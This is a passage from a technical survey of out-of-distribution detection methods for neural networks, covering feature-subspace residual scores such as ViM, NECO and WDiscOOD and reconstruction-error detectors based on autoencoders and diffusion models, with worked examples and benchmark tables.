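so on the training data it is, on average, as large as the largest real logit. Wang and colleagues also tried larger and smaller multiples of α, and none was better overall. Finally, ViM appends l₀ to the real logits and applies softmax. The detector score is the probability of the virtual class:

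ViM(x) = exp(l₀) / [exp(l₀) + exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C)]

In the four-feature example, b is zero, so the origin does not move. Suppose the training inputs have an average top logit of 4 and an average residual of 0.5, so α = 8. The input (4, 0, 5, 0) has a virtual logit of 0 and a ViM score of 1/(e⁴ + 2), or about 0.02, so it passes as familiar. The input (4, 0, 0, 1) has a virtual logit of 8 and a score of about 0.98. A typical training input, with a top logit of 4 and a residual of 0.5, scores about 0.5, so a sensible threshold is well above 0.5. The input (4, 0, 0, 0.2), which CORE could flag by its direction, scores only 0.08 because its residual is shorter than average.

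There is a simpler way to write the score. The function −log(1/s − 1) rises whenever s rises, so applying it to every ViM score leaves their order unchanged. The result is

α‖Rᵀx‖ − log[exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C)] = α‖Rᵀx‖ + E(x)

which is the scaled residual plus the energy. The two inputs above get −4.02 and 3.98. This form also shows how a large logit can hide a residual. The input (12, 0, 0, 1) has the same residual as (4, 0, 0, 1), but its score is 8 − 12 = −4, about the same as that of the input with no residual.

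### How much the residual added

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on ImageNet classifiers with four OOD data sets: OpenImage-O, a varied collection that people checked image by image; close-up photographs of textures; plants and animals from iNaturalist; and ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool detectors. For each data set, the table gives the average residual length and the AUROC for BiT, a convolutional network.

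| | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% | 78.5% |
| Principal residual | 80.6% | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Average residual length | 5.04 | 8.16 | 4.65 | 5.16 | |

The residual works extremely well on textures but worse than energy on iNaturalist. Across the data sets, its AUROC falls in the same order as the residual length, from textures down to iNaturalist. A photograph of an unfamiliar plant probably has features similar to those of the plants and animals in ImageNet, whereas a close-up of a surface contains no complete object. ViM beats both the residual and energy on every data set, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other. On iNaturalist, however, two methods that use only the logits or the energy of clipped features did better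 than ViM. Among earlier methods, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest average AUROC, at 86.6%.

The gain was smaller on ViT-B/16, where energy averaged 94.9%, the residual 92.9% and ViM 96.2%. That network had first been trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K collection, which left less room for improvement. On four other networks, the residual alone beat energy every time, and ViM scored one to four points higher still. These results were the state of the art in 2022. ViM has done less well in later tests on classes close to the known ones.

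### Neural collapse and the empty directions

There is a theoretical reason to expect training features to leave many directions almost empty. Engineers often continue to train a network after it classifies every training example correctly. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what then happens to the features, a pattern known as neural collapse. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, summarise it in four properties:

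1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, so that variation within a class nearly vanishes.
2. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. Each class's column of weights lines up with its class mean.
4. The classifier increasingly picks the class whose mean is nearest.

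The means of C classes in this arrangement span C − 1 dimensions. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes and 512 features, the training features would therefore vary in only nine directions. Ndiour and colleagues found 29 directions, which is more than nine but still a small fraction of 512. Training features vary very little outside these directions, and training does not directly require unfamiliar inputs to stay within them, so even a modest departure could be noticeable.

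The third property also connects this residual with the null space. If the weights and the class means line up perfectly, they span the same directions, so apart from the choice of origin, the classifier ignores exactly the directions in which the training data do not vary. NuSA and the principal residual can disagree because real networks do not collapse fully.

Collapse explains why familiar inputs have small residuals, but not why unfamiliar inputs should have large ones. Ben Ammar and colleagues therefore propose a fifth property, that the average OOD feature vector becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training continues. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the angles between the class means and the average features of two OOD data sets, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. In both networks, the deviation from a right angle became small.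 These results describe only averages, and Ben Ammar and colleagues note that their theorem does too. Individual unfamiliar inputs can still lie in the known classes' directions and cancel out in the mean.

NECO, their detector, measures the part inside the principal subspace. If the columns of V are the D leading directions, it computes

NECO(x) = ‖Vᵀx‖ / ‖x‖

A low share suggests an unfamiliar input. Since the squared lengths inside and outside the subspace add up to ‖x‖², the squared share equals

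1 − (‖Rᵀx‖ / ‖x‖)²

With the same subspace and origin, NECO therefore ranks inputs the same way as the residual divided by the length of the whole vector. ViM's residual is not divided by that length. In the four-feature example, (4, 0, 0, 1) has a longer residual than (1, 0, 0, 0.5), but NECO ranks the second as more suspicious because the ratio of its length within the main directions to its whole length is 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the first.

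For transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues also multiply the share by the largest logit, which restores class evidence. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, this gave an average AUROC of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 93.0% and 33.1% for the largest logit alone and 93.6% and 29.5% for ViM. On SwinV2, another transformer, NECO cut FPR95 from 67.2% to 59.2%.

The results on small photographs fit the idea that collapse helps mainly with plainly different inputs. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO detected house numbers with an AUROC of 88.6%, compared with 77.3% for the maximum softmax probability. NECO did worse than the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, whose classes are much closer to the known ones, with an AUROC of 70.3% compared with 75.4%. The features of CIFAR-10 images probably collapse towards the known classes too.

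### Splitting the features by what separates the classes

PCA keeps the directions in which the training features vary most, whether or not that variation has anything to do with the classes. Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *WDiscOOD*, split the features by how well each direction separates the classes. They use linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions w that maximise

J(w) = wᵀS_b w / wᵀS_w w

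Here S_b measures the spread of the class means, and S_w measures the spread of the training features around their own class means. Before this step, the method whitens the features, which means it rescales them so that the variation within classes is equally large in every direction.

WDiscOOD then scores two parts. In the discriminative part g(x), which contains the directions with the highest J, a familiar input should lie near the mean of some class. In the remaining part h(x), the classes overlap, so a familiar input should lie near the centre of all the training data. With higher meaning more suspicious, the detector score is

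s_WD(x) = min_c ‖g(x) − g_c‖ + β‖h(x) − h̄‖

where g_c is the mean of class c in the discriminative part, h̄ is the overall mean in the rest, and β is 5 for ResNet-50 and 1 for ViT-B/16.

For ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues kept 1,000 discriminative directions. The means of 1,000 classes can differ in at most 999 directions, so in theory they coincide in the remaining ones, where a single centre is enough. Scoring inputs by the remaining directions alone gave an average AUROC of 86.6% on ResNet-50 and 93.7% on ViT-B/16, compared with 84.0% and 92.4% for ViM's residual. Without whitening, the complete score fell from 87.2% to 81.2% on ResNet-50 when it used ordinary distances.

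The discriminative part had the lower FPR95 on two sets of scenes and on iNaturalist, while the remaining part did better on textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. WDiscOOD needs no logits, so it can work with an image encoder that has no classifier. On CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions, it averaged 75.7%, barely above the Mahalanobis distance at 75.3%.

A later test shows how much such results depend on the network. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same six OOD data sets as Chen and colleagues. The table compares average AUROC.

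| Detector score | ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49.8% | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.6% | 68.4% | 94.3% |
| ViM | 84.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% |
| NECO | not tested | 75.2% | 94.4% |
| WDiscOOD | 87.2% | 70.0% | 94.4% |

The first two columns are for the same architecture, but the large differences between them suggest that the networks had different trained weights. Energy is no better than guessing on one and does fairly well on the other, while WDiscOOD and the Mahalanobis distance do far worse on the second. ViM performs nearly the same on both, presumably because one of its two components works when the other fails. On ViT-B/16, the choice of score makes little difference.

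ViM is not always so stable. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and found an average AUROC of 67.6%, compared with 86.0% for energy. Wang and colleagues had warned that a method with no training of its own depends on the quality of the network's features.

Guo and colleagues point out that these subspace scores belong to one family of distances:

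d²(x) = (x − a)ᵀM(x − a)

The vector a is a reference point, and the matrix M sets the weight of each direction. The principal residual gives weight 1 to every direction outside the principal subspace and 0 to every direction inside it. NECO reverses these weights, then divides by the length of the feature vector. The Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by the inverse of its variance.

Their own detector changes M for every input. It takes the input's residual r, subtracts rrᵀ from the covariance matrix Σ of the features around their class means, and inverts the result. On ResNet-50, this reached an AUROC of 87.4%, well above the other scores in the table. Guo and colleagues explain that the change makes the distance more sensitive to deviations along r. The algebra suggests otherwise. If m is the class mean minus the rest of the input (x − r), the squared distance works out as

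(q − 1) − (s − 1)² / (p − 1)

with p = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, q = mᵀΣ⁻¹m and s = rᵀΣ⁻¹m. Guo and colleagues measured p and found it far above 1. In that range, doubling r roughly quadruples both the top and the bottom of the fraction (or leaves the fraction negligible), so the length of the residual hardly affects the score. The improvement on ResNet-50 may therefore come from discounting a residual that was unreliable in that network.

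### Curved patterns in the features

All of these methods divide the feature space into flat subspaces, which may not match the shape of the training data. Suppose the training features form a ring. The smallest flat subspace that contains the ring also contains its empty centre, so an input at the centre has no residual even though no training input lies near it.

To handle curved patterns, kernel PCA first maps each feature vector x to a longer vector Φ(x) of non-linear functions of x. It then applies ordinary PCA to the mapped vectors, which gives a principal subspace and a residual. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) takes its mapping from a detector that measures the distance to nearby training examples. That detector works well only if it first scales every feature vector to length 1. CoP, the simpler of the paper's two methods, does this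 scaling and then applies PCA.

The other method, CoRP, adds a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two scaled vectors as

k(x₁, x₂) = exp(−γ‖x₁/‖x₁‖ − x₂/‖x₂‖‖²)

The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and falls as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Exact kernel PCA would need this number for every pair of training images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million of them, so the table of similarities would have 1.6 trillion entries. CoRP instead computes M random cosines,

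φᵢ(x) = √(2/M) cos(ωᵢᵀx/‖x‖ + uᵢ)

where the vectors ωᵢ and the angles uᵢ are random but stay the same for all inputs. The inner product of two such lists approximates k, so ordinary PCA on the lists approximates kernel PCA. The cost per input then depends on M instead of on the number of training images.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in an extended study also titled *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a reason for the scaling. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have feature vectors of different lengths, which distorts the comparison with a centre computed from familiar ones. A short vector also leaves a short residual even if much of it lies outside the principal subspace. The extended method replaces the random cosines with similarities to a small set of training examples, called landmarks, and uses the classifier's confidence to choose more of them from near the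 edges of the training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), which compares many detectors, used 2,000 to 5,000 landmarks.

Curvature's share of the gain is less clear. Fang and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel without the scaling detects very poorly, so much of the gain must come from the scaling. Ndiour and colleagues had earlier compared linear and kernel PCA at three depths of the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs. At the feature layer nearest the output, the linear residual had an AUROC of 96.7% and the kernel version 93.9%. At the middle layer, the linear residual was no better than guessing, at 48.5%, while the kernel version reached 92.4%. At the earliest of the three, the figures were 77.2% and 98.5%. In this network, modeling curvature helped at the two earlier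 layers but not at the one most detectors use. Ndiour and colleagues also tuned the settings on a separate OOD data set, which ViM does not need.

### Giving small residuals more weight

A score based on the whole feature vector can miss an unfamiliar input even when its residual is unusual. For a WideResNet, Peng and colleagues found that the total variance inside the principal subspace was 28 times the total outside it on CIFAR-10 and 490 times on CIFAR-100. At the CIFAR-100 ratio, if an input is typical except that its residual is twice as long as usual, the residual's contribution to the squared distance from the mean rises from 1 unit to 4, but the total rises by only 0.6%, from 491 to 494. A score that measured only the residual's length would double. Peng and colleagues call this masking of the residual "semantic hegemony" and trace it to neural collapse, which concentrates the features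 in a few directions.

Their remedy, D-KNN, is a nearest-neighbour detector that handles the two parts separately. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and splits it into a principal part and a residual. It then adds the training mean to each part, rescales the result to length 1, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example. It standardises both distances on the training data, as CORE does with its two scores, and uses their unweighted average as the detector score. A residual that normally varies little therefore counts as much as a principal part that varies a lot.

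On the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 of an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector from 36.8% to 26.7%. The largest gain was on handwritten digits, from 31.3% to 2.3%. Peng and colleagues present the digits as a blind spot of leading detectors, but the weakness is limited to certain scores that use the features, since the energy score already accepted only 0.01% of the digits.

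The paper also reports that, on known classes with added Gaussian noise, D-KNN reached an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector and 79.7% for the maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet, the average FPR95 fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and it rose on textures and ImageNet-O. ReAct, which clips unusually large features and then computes the energy, had a lower average of 53.6%. Separating the two parts therefore helps a nearest-neighbour detector, but weighting them equally is not always right.

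D-KNN rescales the residual as a whole. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, rescale every direction within it. They start from the features of a finished image network and train a small autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. If x̂ is the rebuilt feature vector, the residual is r = x − x̂. MaRS then measures how this residual varies on familiar inputs, records the result in a covariance matrix Σ_r, and computes

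s_MaRS(x) = rᵀΣ_r⁻¹r = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀr)² / λᵢ

where the uᵢ are the eigenvectors of Σ_r and the λᵢ are the variances along them. Suppose that familiar residuals have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A deviation of 1 in the first direction adds 1 to the score, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second adds 25. The plain length of the residual would rank the two deviations the other way round.

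Di Salvo and colleagues measured such an imbalance in microscope images of tissue. Fewer than a third of the residual's directions held over 90% of its variance. For cell images from an unrelated medical use, they divided the squared deviation in each direction by its normal size. On average, this ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the others.

The MaRS tests used tissue images, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Many of the shifts were covariate shifts, such as images from a different scanner, or X-rays of children when the training images showed adults. The table gives AUROC averaged over five tests.

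| Detector score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.8% |
| ViM | 57.4% |
| Autoencoder residual, plain length | 81.6% |
| PCA residual, plain length | 85.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance on scaled features | 85.3% |
| MaRS | 86.0% |

Weighting the directions improved the autoencoder residual's score by 4.4 points, which supports the idea. But the weighted version beats an ordinary PCA residual by only one point, so most of the gain made up for the autoencoder doing worse than PCA. MaRS also needs features from before the network's final normalisation step, because that step evens out the variances the weighting depends on. On skin lesions, where the OOD images showed a different type of lesion, even MaRS reached only 59.2%.

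ViM's poor result in the same test shows that class evidence can make detection worse. Its logits came from a simple classifier that Di Salvo and colleagues trained on top of the features, and the confidence of such a classifier was barely better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs. ViM gives the logits and the residual equal weight on the training data, even when the logits are uninformative. Here the logits probably masked a residual that would have worked well alone.

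## Reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliarity

The residuals in the previous section come from a classifier's features. One can also train a separate model to rebuild its own input and measure what it gets wrong, which takes no classifier and no labels. The usual model is an autoencoder, the kind of network that MaRS applied to features. Its encoder g compresses an input x into a code, a list of numbers that is normally much shorter than x, and its decoder h tries to recover x from the code alone. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error

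e(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖²

on the training data. After training, e(x) serves as the detector score.

A short code cannot represent every possible input, so the network has to use regularities in its training data. An autoencoder for photographs of faces can save space because every face has two eyes above a mouth. A truck lacks these regularities, so its code should lose more. The method therefore assumes that an autoencoder trained only on familiar inputs reconstructs them better than unfamiliar ones. Training directly reduces errors on familiar inputs, but it includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't ensure that their errors are large.

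The idea dates from the 1990s. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, trained an autoencoder on positive examples of a concept and classified whatever it rebuilt badly as negative. According to *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, this method was more accurate than an ordinary supervised network on two of three real-world tasks and equally accurate on the third. Hawkins, He and colleagues (2002), in *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks*, used autoencoders, which they called replicator neural networks, to find unusual database records, with fraud detection and data cleaning in mind.

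The simplest autoencoder is linear. Its encoder multiplies the input by one matrix and its decoder multiplies the code by another. Suppose the training data have a mean of zero, the code has D numbers, and the columns of V are the D leading principal directions of the data. At the optimum, the encoder is CVᵀ and the decoder is VC⁻¹, where C can be any invertible matrix. C then cancels:

h(g(x)) = VC⁻¹CVᵀx = VVᵀx

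The output is the projection of x onto the principal subspace, so e(x) is the squared length of the principal residual, as in PCA. The only difference from the previous section is that x is now the raw input.

### Perfect reconstruction far from the training data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, revisit a proof that such a model can rebuild inputs perfectly at any distance from its training data. Take any list c of D numbers and let a = Vc. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix and

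VVᵀa = VVᵀVc = Vc = a

The reconstruction error of a is zero for every c. The distance from a to a training point xᵢ is at least ‖c − Vᵀxᵢ‖, because a projection cannot move two points further apart. The codes Vᵀxᵢ of a finite training set lie in a bounded region, so we can choose c as far from all of them as we like.

For example, suppose the training data are spread evenly along the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the code is a single number. The only principal direction is (1, 1)/√2. The input (1000, 1000) lies along this direction, so the autoencoder rebuilds it exactly and its error is 0, although the nearest training point is about 1,413 units away. The input (1, −1) is perpendicular to this direction, so its code is 0, the decoder returns (0, 0), and the error is 2, although the nearest training point is only about 1.4 units away. A detector based on reconstruction error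 would flag (1, −1) and accept (1000, 1000).

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, often because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the line example, the encoder can add a constant that keeps the code positive for all the training data, and the decoder can subtract it. The autoencoder still rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly, but not (−1000, −1000), whose code would be negative. Bouman and Heskes explain that in larger networks, no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one there.

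They tested this on points in a plane, using autoencoders with a one-number code. With ReLU units and a single cluster of training points, the reconstruction error was close to zero in a region well outside the cluster, lower than in much of the cluster itself. Training on a curved band of points produced even larger regions like this. Autoencoders with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did not extrapolate this way. With two clusters, however, both kinds of network had low error in part of the gap between the clusters.

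Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They decoded a grid of codes into images, fed each image back into the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. One code outside the range of the training digits produced a figure that shares some strokes with the digits but resembles none of them. Its error was only 0.014, while the lowest error of any training digit was 8.47.

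These two numbers exaggerate the danger. The decoder drew the strange figure, so the figure contains only details that the decoder can produce from two numbers, and every real digit has quirks beyond those. The search proves that blind spots exist, but not that unfamiliar images from other sources often fall into them. The blind spots also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some vanished and reappeared during training. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this autoencoder in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* and tested it on the seven other digits, where it reached an AUROC of 86.6%. It is therefore a usable detector of ordinary unfamiliar digits, but its user cannot find the blind spots from familiar data alone.

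What gives (1000, 1000) away is its code, which is about 1,700 standard deviations from the average training code. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore add a distance in the code space to the error:

s(x) = α·d(g(x)) + β·e(x)

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance from the average training code. The constants α and β divide each term by its standard deviation on held-out familiar inputs, so that neither dominates. The first term flags (1000, 1000) as unfamiliar, and the second flags (1, −1).

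Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders on one handwritten digit at a time and used the other nine as OOD inputs. With the code length that worked best for reconstruction error alone, adding the distance lowered FPR95 for eight of the ten digits, and the average fell from 42% to 31%. For autoencoders trained on 5s, though, FPR95 rose from 27% to 66%. Each test had only one familiar class, which suits a distance measured from one average code. If the familiar codes form two clusters, their average lies between them, and an image that mixes the two classes can get a smaller distance than any example of either.

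A memory module replaces a stray code instead of measuring it. In the version that Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, proposed, the network learns N typical codes m₁ to m_N during training. For a new input, it compares the code with each stored item by cosine similarity and turns the similarities into weights with a softmax. It sets very small weights to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and passes only the weighted average to the decoder:

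ẑ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

The decoder cannot receive a code outside the range of the stored codes, so in the line example it could not produce (1000, 1000). An autoencoder of this kind trained on 5s reconstructed a handwritten 9 as a 5 of similar shape, which left a large error.

Gong and colleagues measured modest gains. When one class at a time was treated as familiar, the memory raised the average AUROC from 96.2% to 97.5% on handwritten digits and from 57.1% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10. On surveillance video of a walkway, where vehicles and bicycles counted as abnormal, it rose from 91.7% to 94.1%. However, an average of several stored codes can still describe something unfamiliar, and Bouman and Heskes point out that the restriction makes the network much worse at rebuilding inputs in general. In *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Zhang and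 colleagues (2020) tried to make the restriction fit the data better. They trained the network so that most familiar codes fall inside the region that averages of stored items can reach, leaving abnormal ones outside it.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

An autoencoder can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs that lie between the groups it was trained on or combine their parts. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained autoencoders on nine of the ten handwritten digits and used the tenth as the OOD class. The average AUROC was only 67.7%. For the digit 1 it was 13.1%, so the autoencoder usually rebuilt the unfamiliar 1s better than the digits it had trained on. Results were also poor for 4, 7 and 9. Yoon and colleagues suggest that these digits can be drawn with strokes from other digits. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

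No distance from the training codes reliably solves this, because the code of a combination may be perfectly ordinary. Their remedy, the normalized autoencoder, changes the training instead. It treats the reconstruction error as defining a probability for every possible image:

p(x) = exp(−e(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the total is fixed, the model can make its training images more probable only by making other images less probable. Each training step lowers the error on some training images and raises it on images sampled from p. If the model can rebuild a 9 without having trained on any, that 9 has a high probability. It should therefore turn up among the samples, and the next step will increase its error. Bouman and Heskes searched a finished network for such images, whereas this method searches for them throughout training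 and raises their error.

The hard part is the sampling, which takes many small random steps towards images with a lower error, and a full search at every training step would take too long. Yoon and colleagues shorten it by first searching among the codes for ones that decode into well-rebuilt images, then continuing from those images pixel by pixel. This raised the average AUROC in the digit test from 67.7% to 95.5%, and the result for the digit 1 from 13.1% to 91.9%. With two standard ways of starting the search, the averages were 67.9% and 68.2%, about the same as with no remedy. The probability model therefore helps little unless the sampler finds the images that the network wrongly rebuilds. The method also takes more computation to train, and on images it worked well only if Yoon and colleagues first trained the network as an ordinary autoencoder.

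### Copying, contaminated data and easy images

The code is supposed to be a bottleneck, because if it is wide enough, the network can copy whatever it receives. Denouden and colleagues varied the code length from 2 numbers to 798, about the number of pixels in their images. For autoencoders trained on images of the digit 2, the AUROC of reconstruction error was 87.2% with 2 numbers and 90.0% with 4, but fell to 69.6% with 64 and 65.2% with 798. Adding the distance in code space raised the AUROC to 93.7% with 64 numbers but lowered it to 59.9% with 798. The best length also varied from digit to digit. Copying cannot explain the blind spots that Bouman and Heskes found, since their code had only two numbers.

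Unfamiliar inputs in the training set cause a different failure, because training then teaches the network to rebuild them. A single outlier can be enough to cause this in a linear autoencoder. For example, an autoencoder with a one-number code might be trained on a hundred points spread evenly along the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), plus the point (1000, −1000). These data vary far more along (1, −1) than along (1, 1), so the code records position along (1, −1). The autoencoder rebuilds the outlier perfectly and turns every other point into (0, 0). A two-number code could represent both directions, but then the network would rebuild every point in the plane.

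Reconstruction error depends on how complex an image is, as well as how familiar it is. A plain surface is easy to reconstruct whatever the network was trained on, while foliage is hard even for a network trained on foliage. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, trained one autoencoder on photographs of house numbers and another on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles have more complicated textures. The first detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 99.4%. The second detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 3.2%, because it nearly always reconstructed the unfamiliar images better than the familiar ones. Treating low error as the sign of unfamiliarity would fix the second detector, but it would make the first one fail.

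Blur has the same effect. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp images. This type of autoencoder encodes each image as a small cloud of codes instead of a single one. The model's output kept mainly the coarse structure of an image, and a blurred image contains little else. Under the strongest blur, the model's squared error was roughly a ninth of its error on clean images. Its average AUROC over seven tests with blur was 13.3%.

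The normalized autoencoder does much better than an ordinary one on easy images, because its sampler tends to find them. Yoon and colleagues tested both with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Their ordinary autoencoder detected uniformly grey images with an AUROC of 0.6% and house numbers with 17.5%, while the normalized one reached 96.3% and 92.0%. However, they used a further OOD data set to choose their models' settings.

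### Rebuilding too much or too little

Yamaç and colleagues describe many of these failures in terms of the set of inputs a model can rebuild. Ideally, this set contains all the familiar inputs and nothing else. If it is too broad, unfamiliar inputs get small errors and go undetected. A set that is too narrow causes false alarms because some familiar inputs get large errors.

Suppose inputs have three features and every familiar input lies in one of two planes, with the form (a, b, 0) or (a, 0, c). The input (0, 1, 1) lies in neither plane. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both planes must also rebuild (0, 1, 1), because a linear function that leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) unchanged also leaves their sum unchanged. In this example, the autoencoder rebuilds every possible input. Yamaç and colleagues call this "join blindness", since the join of several subspaces is the smallest subspace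 that contains them all.

Suppose that the code can hold only one number. The model may keep feature 1, which both planes share, and drop the features that distinguish them. The familiar input (0, 2, 0) then has an error of 4 and the unfamiliar input (0, 1, 1) has an error of 2, so the detector wrongly ranks the familiar input as less familiar. The paper calls this "meet preference", after the meet, the part that all the subspaces share. A nonlinear model can avoid both failures, for example by setting the smaller of features 2 and 3 to zero. It would then rebuild both planes exactly but turn (0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), with an error of 1.

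The analysis treats extrapolation and interpolation as two ways for the set of inputs that the model can rebuild to be too broad. It explains why widening or narrowing the code often replaces one kind of mistake with the other. But its geometric results equate the error with the distance to the nearest input in that set, and a trained network doesn't necessarily output the nearest one.

To teach a network what to leave out, Yamaç and colleagues add a disturbance to a familiar input x, which gives x̃, and feed x̃ to the autoencoder. If x̂ is the output and d measures distance, the extra training loss is

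d(x̂, x) + max[0, α·d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃)]

The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, as in a denoising autoencoder. The second term pushes the output away from the disturbed input, by a margin that grows with the size of the disturbance. A second autoencoder, trained in the same way on the first one's codes, can filter out some of the unfamiliar inputs that the first still reconstructs.

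They tried these changes on the autoencoder for 4s, 5s and 7s. Lengthening its code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 86.6% to 89.3%. The new loss brought it to 89.7%, the second autoencoder to 90.9%, and additional sparsity and masking to 92.9%. The longer code accounts for more than a third of the total gain, and the new loss adds only 0.4 points. The second autoencoder did detect different inputs, such as 1s, which the first rebuilt well.

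The results on damaged photographs are much stronger. Over 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater scenes, the average AUROC rose from 50.4% for an ordinary autoencoder to 94.1%. Training included noise and artificial blur, which makes those tests easier. It did not include rain or underwater scenes, yet the full method averaged 95.8% on rain and 98.5% on underwater scenes. The paper's proven guarantee applies only near the disturbances used in training, so performance on other kinds of unfamiliar input has to be tested.

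### Rebuilding from several levels of noise

An ordinary autoencoder's code length is fixed before training, but the best length depends on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has seen yet. Graham and colleagues avoid this choice by using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. They add noise to the test image and let the model reconstruct the original. A little noise hides only fine detail. As the noise increases, less of the image remains and the model fills in more from what it learned in training, until the output is unrelated to the input. The noise thus acts as a bottleneck that one can adjust after training.

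The method reconstructs each image 100 times, each time from a different noise level. It compares each reconstruction with the original by squared error and by LPIPS, a perceptual distance that measures how much an image classifier's internal features differ between the two pictures. It standardises the 200 results using held-out familiar images and averages them. Graham and colleagues compared this detector with eight others, including several of the earlier remedies, on 15 pairs of data sets, and it had the best average rank. The table gives AUROC for three pairs, with the familiar data named first.

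| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | House numbers, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 3.2% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Autoencoder with distance in code space | 4.5% | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Autoencoder with memory | 4.2% | 98.6% | 69.4% |
| Diffusion, one noise level, squared error | 37.8% | 90.4% | 60.2% |
| Diffusion, 100 noise levels, squared error | 40.2% | 97.3% | 70.3% |
| Diffusion, 100 noise levels, LPIPS | 98.5% | 92.3% | 50.5% |
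| Diffusion, 100 noise levels, both measures | 97.9% | 99.0% | 68.5% |

Neither the distance in code space nor the memory helps with easy images. The diffusion model does, mainly because it measures error with LPIPS rather than because it uses many noise levels. The first column shows that with squared error, the detector still does worse than guessing on house numbers. On faces, however, LPIPS is no better than guessing. Combining the two measures makes the detector more reliable, but it is still worse than a plain autoencoder on faces.

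The results on medical images were better and more consistent. The familiar data were images of one type, such as chest X-rays or head CT scans, and five other types served as OOD inputs. The diffusion detector's AUROC was at least 99.3% in every test, at two image sizes, while the ordinary autoencoder's ranged from 89.5% to 99.7%. However, these image types differ greatly in content, and a hospital might need to detect much subtler differences.

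Speed is the main practical drawback. The full procedure runs the network 5,050 times per image, which may be acceptable for a medical scan but not for a self-driving car. Using 25 reconstructions instead of 100 cut this to 1,225 runs and lowered AUROC by only 0.6 points on average. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a variant that needs less computation, designed for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. A diffusion model rebuilds each state and action in a single pass at a randomly chosen noise level, and the method flags those whose error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

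Even a perfect diffusion model can rank inputs the wrong way round. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove this by splitting the difference between the average OOD error and the average ID error into two parts:

difference in error = difference in difficulty + mismatch

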